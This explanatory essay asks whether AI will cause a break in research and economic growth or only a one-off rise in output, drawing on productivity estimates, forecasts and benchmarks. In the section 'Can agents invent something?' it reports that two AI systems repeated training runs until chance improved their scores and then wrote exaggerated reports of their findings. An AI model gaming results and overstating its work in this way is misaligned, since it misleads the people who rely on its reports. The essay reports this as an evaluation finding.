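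EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports that if AI did all the work that requires no physical activity, research output could rise up to 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. By Amdahl's law, these figures would imply that physical work makes up about 7% of the original effort in computer science and 25–33% in chemistry and biology.

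Those figures describe AI that doesn't exist yet. By the same estimates, broad use of today's AI could double output in some fields. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026) that current AI could take over 27% to 52% of researchers' hours, depending on the field, with a median of 38%. If researchers put the saved time into more work of the same kind, saving 38% of their hours would raise output to 1.6 times its current level.

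Even a large rise in research output doesn't guarantee a break. Suppose AI made research four times as productive in every field, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's exponents held. Technology growth would jump from 1.25% a year to 5%, average about 3.7% over the first decade, and then drift back towards 1.25%, because the extra discoveries would use up the easier ideas sooner. Technology would end up about 1.8 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, or about three times as advanced if research output rose 15-fold. Both gains are enormous, but by the definition above they are one-off rises in level.

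Physical work already seems to be holding up research. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They spent most of that time on more research, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of AI output to check. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes the same study as showing that researchers use AI heavily but benefit less from it in the laboratory.

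Some of the slowest steps in research happen outside the science itself. According to Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, a biomedical grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and recruiting patients for a study takes years. If a study spends 18 months waiting for money, two years recruiting and a year on analysis and writing, making the last part ten times faster shortens the study from 4.5 years to 3.6. Funders could decide faster if they wanted to, so the funding delay is due more to institutions than to the limits of AI. Cells will still grow at the same rate, though an agent that chooses experiments well can run fewer of them.

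AI research needs computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues say the limited evidence available would rule out an explosion in AI progress driven by software alone if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Experiments may not have to grow that much, since researchers can sometimes predict large-scale results from small tests, but nobody outside the AI companies knows. Progress is also limited by training time, which can be three months or more for a leading model. A company training one model after another could therefore finish only about four a year, even if all its other research took no time. Improving the same model repeatedly after its main training would partly avoid this delay.

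### Testing the conditions on AI research

AI research should be the field most likely to break its historical pattern, because it is almost entirely digital and computers can often score its results. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure had been about 9% since coding agents appeared. That is well short of the threshold, but the effect had been getting stronger. The estimate also relies on AI companies' reports of how much faster their engineers work.

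Two months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that Anthropic is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

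They reached these dates by several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Run a full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

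The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the methods depend on data from one company. The earliest date is also the least convincing. Less than three months before, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was under 4% even in the group's most aggressive version of the full model. Keeping only the few runs that predicted it means relying on the model's most extreme settings, when it may be better to conclude that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but couldn't identify it with any confidence.

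The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, and an August 2026 update barely changed the dates. Changing a forecast on strong new evidence is sensible, and METR's finding surprised METR too. But with swings this large, 2027 is better treated as a serious possibility than as a firm date.

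A superhuman AI researcher wouldn't necessarily remove the bottlenecks. The definition of "superhuman" compares AI alone with people alone, so people might still do some essential part of the work better. Everyone would also still have to wait for experiments to run.

### Can agents invent something?

Extrapolations assume that AI will learn to do the parts of research it does badly now. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) tested one of the hardest parts. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each, with no internet access, and asked for a new way to improve a model after its main training. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the paper describing that technique.

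GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. It seemed to be adapted from older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both systems repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote reports that exaggerated their findings, so a person would have had to check everything.

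Newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training did better but still fell short, so the idea was hard to carry out as well as to think of. An important weakness of the test is that it covers only one invention, which the researchers chose because it had worked. Most human researchers given the same budget would probably not have matched it either. A fair comparison would give several people the same task and computers.

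*TasteVal* did include people. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results, which researchers call taste. The benchmark has eight problems in AI research. The model being tested proposed experiments, a separate coding agent carried them out, and the model decided what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. At least two human experts attempted each problem with the same coding agent and the same limits, and the best human attempt set the standard:

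compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 scored a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It matched the best expert with less than half the computing time and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

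This is the most direct evidence that AI could ease the shortage of computing power, since choosing experiments twice as well has the same effect as running them twice as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into Cunningham and colleagues' model and found that AI progress would sustain itself across most of the plausible range, but only if AI ran all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of the range, and nowhere in the range once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

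On the same benchmark, the quality of the models' final answers has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models now reach a good result much sooner, but the best result they can reach is improving at the old pace. In real research, the scoring rule is often hidden. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four problems, the compute multiplier fell by about half, although the sample was too small to be sure.

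None of the 540 model submissions that they classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. This resembles Owen and Bye's result, except that the human experts' submissions contained none either. Forty hours on one processor may be too little time and computing power to invent one. Together, the two tests suggest that agents can now search efficiently for improvements to a known kind of solution, and that nobody has yet shown them finding a new kind in AI research without help.

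### How likely is a break?

The case for a break is strongest in AI software. Estimates of r are above 1, the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled, and models are quickly getting better at choosing experiments. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's findings, nothing observed so far would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A lack of inventions might matter little if many small improvements add up, as they have for most of AI's history. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

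AI progress has always come with rapid growth in computing power, and nobody has seen it accelerate without that growth. Agents may also be worst at the work that matters most once the small improvements run out. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) simulates research in which AI makes existing ideas easier to combine, but researchers respond by combining ideas that are more alike. Past a certain point in the simulation, more automation slows the growth of knowledge. This shows that more research doesn't always lead to more discovery, though the result depends on the formulas chosen for the simulation.

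A break in national output is a much stronger claim than a break in AI software, because AI would have to speed up work such as building power stations, testing drugs and caring for patients. The economy-wide evidence on φ is firmly against such a break. The main disagreement is over whether very capable AI would soon produce robots and automated laboratories good enough to take over most physical work. People who expect this have a consistent argument for explosive growth. If the physical share of the work instead shrinks slowly, we should expect a large one-off rise in output spread over decades, even if AI software improves very fast. The slower path seems more likely for the next ten years, because machines that do physical work take time to build and install, however quickly AI designs them.

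Several observations would help to tell these futures apart.

| What to watch | Suggests a break | Suggests a one-off rise |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in AI research productivity per point of capability | Passes 15% and keeps rising | Stays near 9% or falls |
| Pace of AI progress when computing power grows slowly | Keeps accelerating | Slows down too |
| Tests like Owen and Bye's, with new human inventions | Models match the human gain without having seen the method | Models only adapt known methods |
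| Quality of final answers on *TasteVal* | Doubles much faster than every 14.6 months | Keeps its old pace |
| Share of research spending that goes to people | Falls towards zero | Levels off, for example at a third |
| Backlog of untested hypotheses in biology and chemistry | Shrinks while output rises | Keeps growing |
| National productivity growth once most firms use agents | Stays far above 2% | Returns to about 2% |

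The signs from AI research could appear within a year or two, while the last sign may take more than a decade. AI companies hold most of the early evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring these companies to report how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research, and what share of research contributions comes from AI. Without those figures, outsiders can measure how fast AI is improving but will struggle to tell whether AI is speeding up its own progress.
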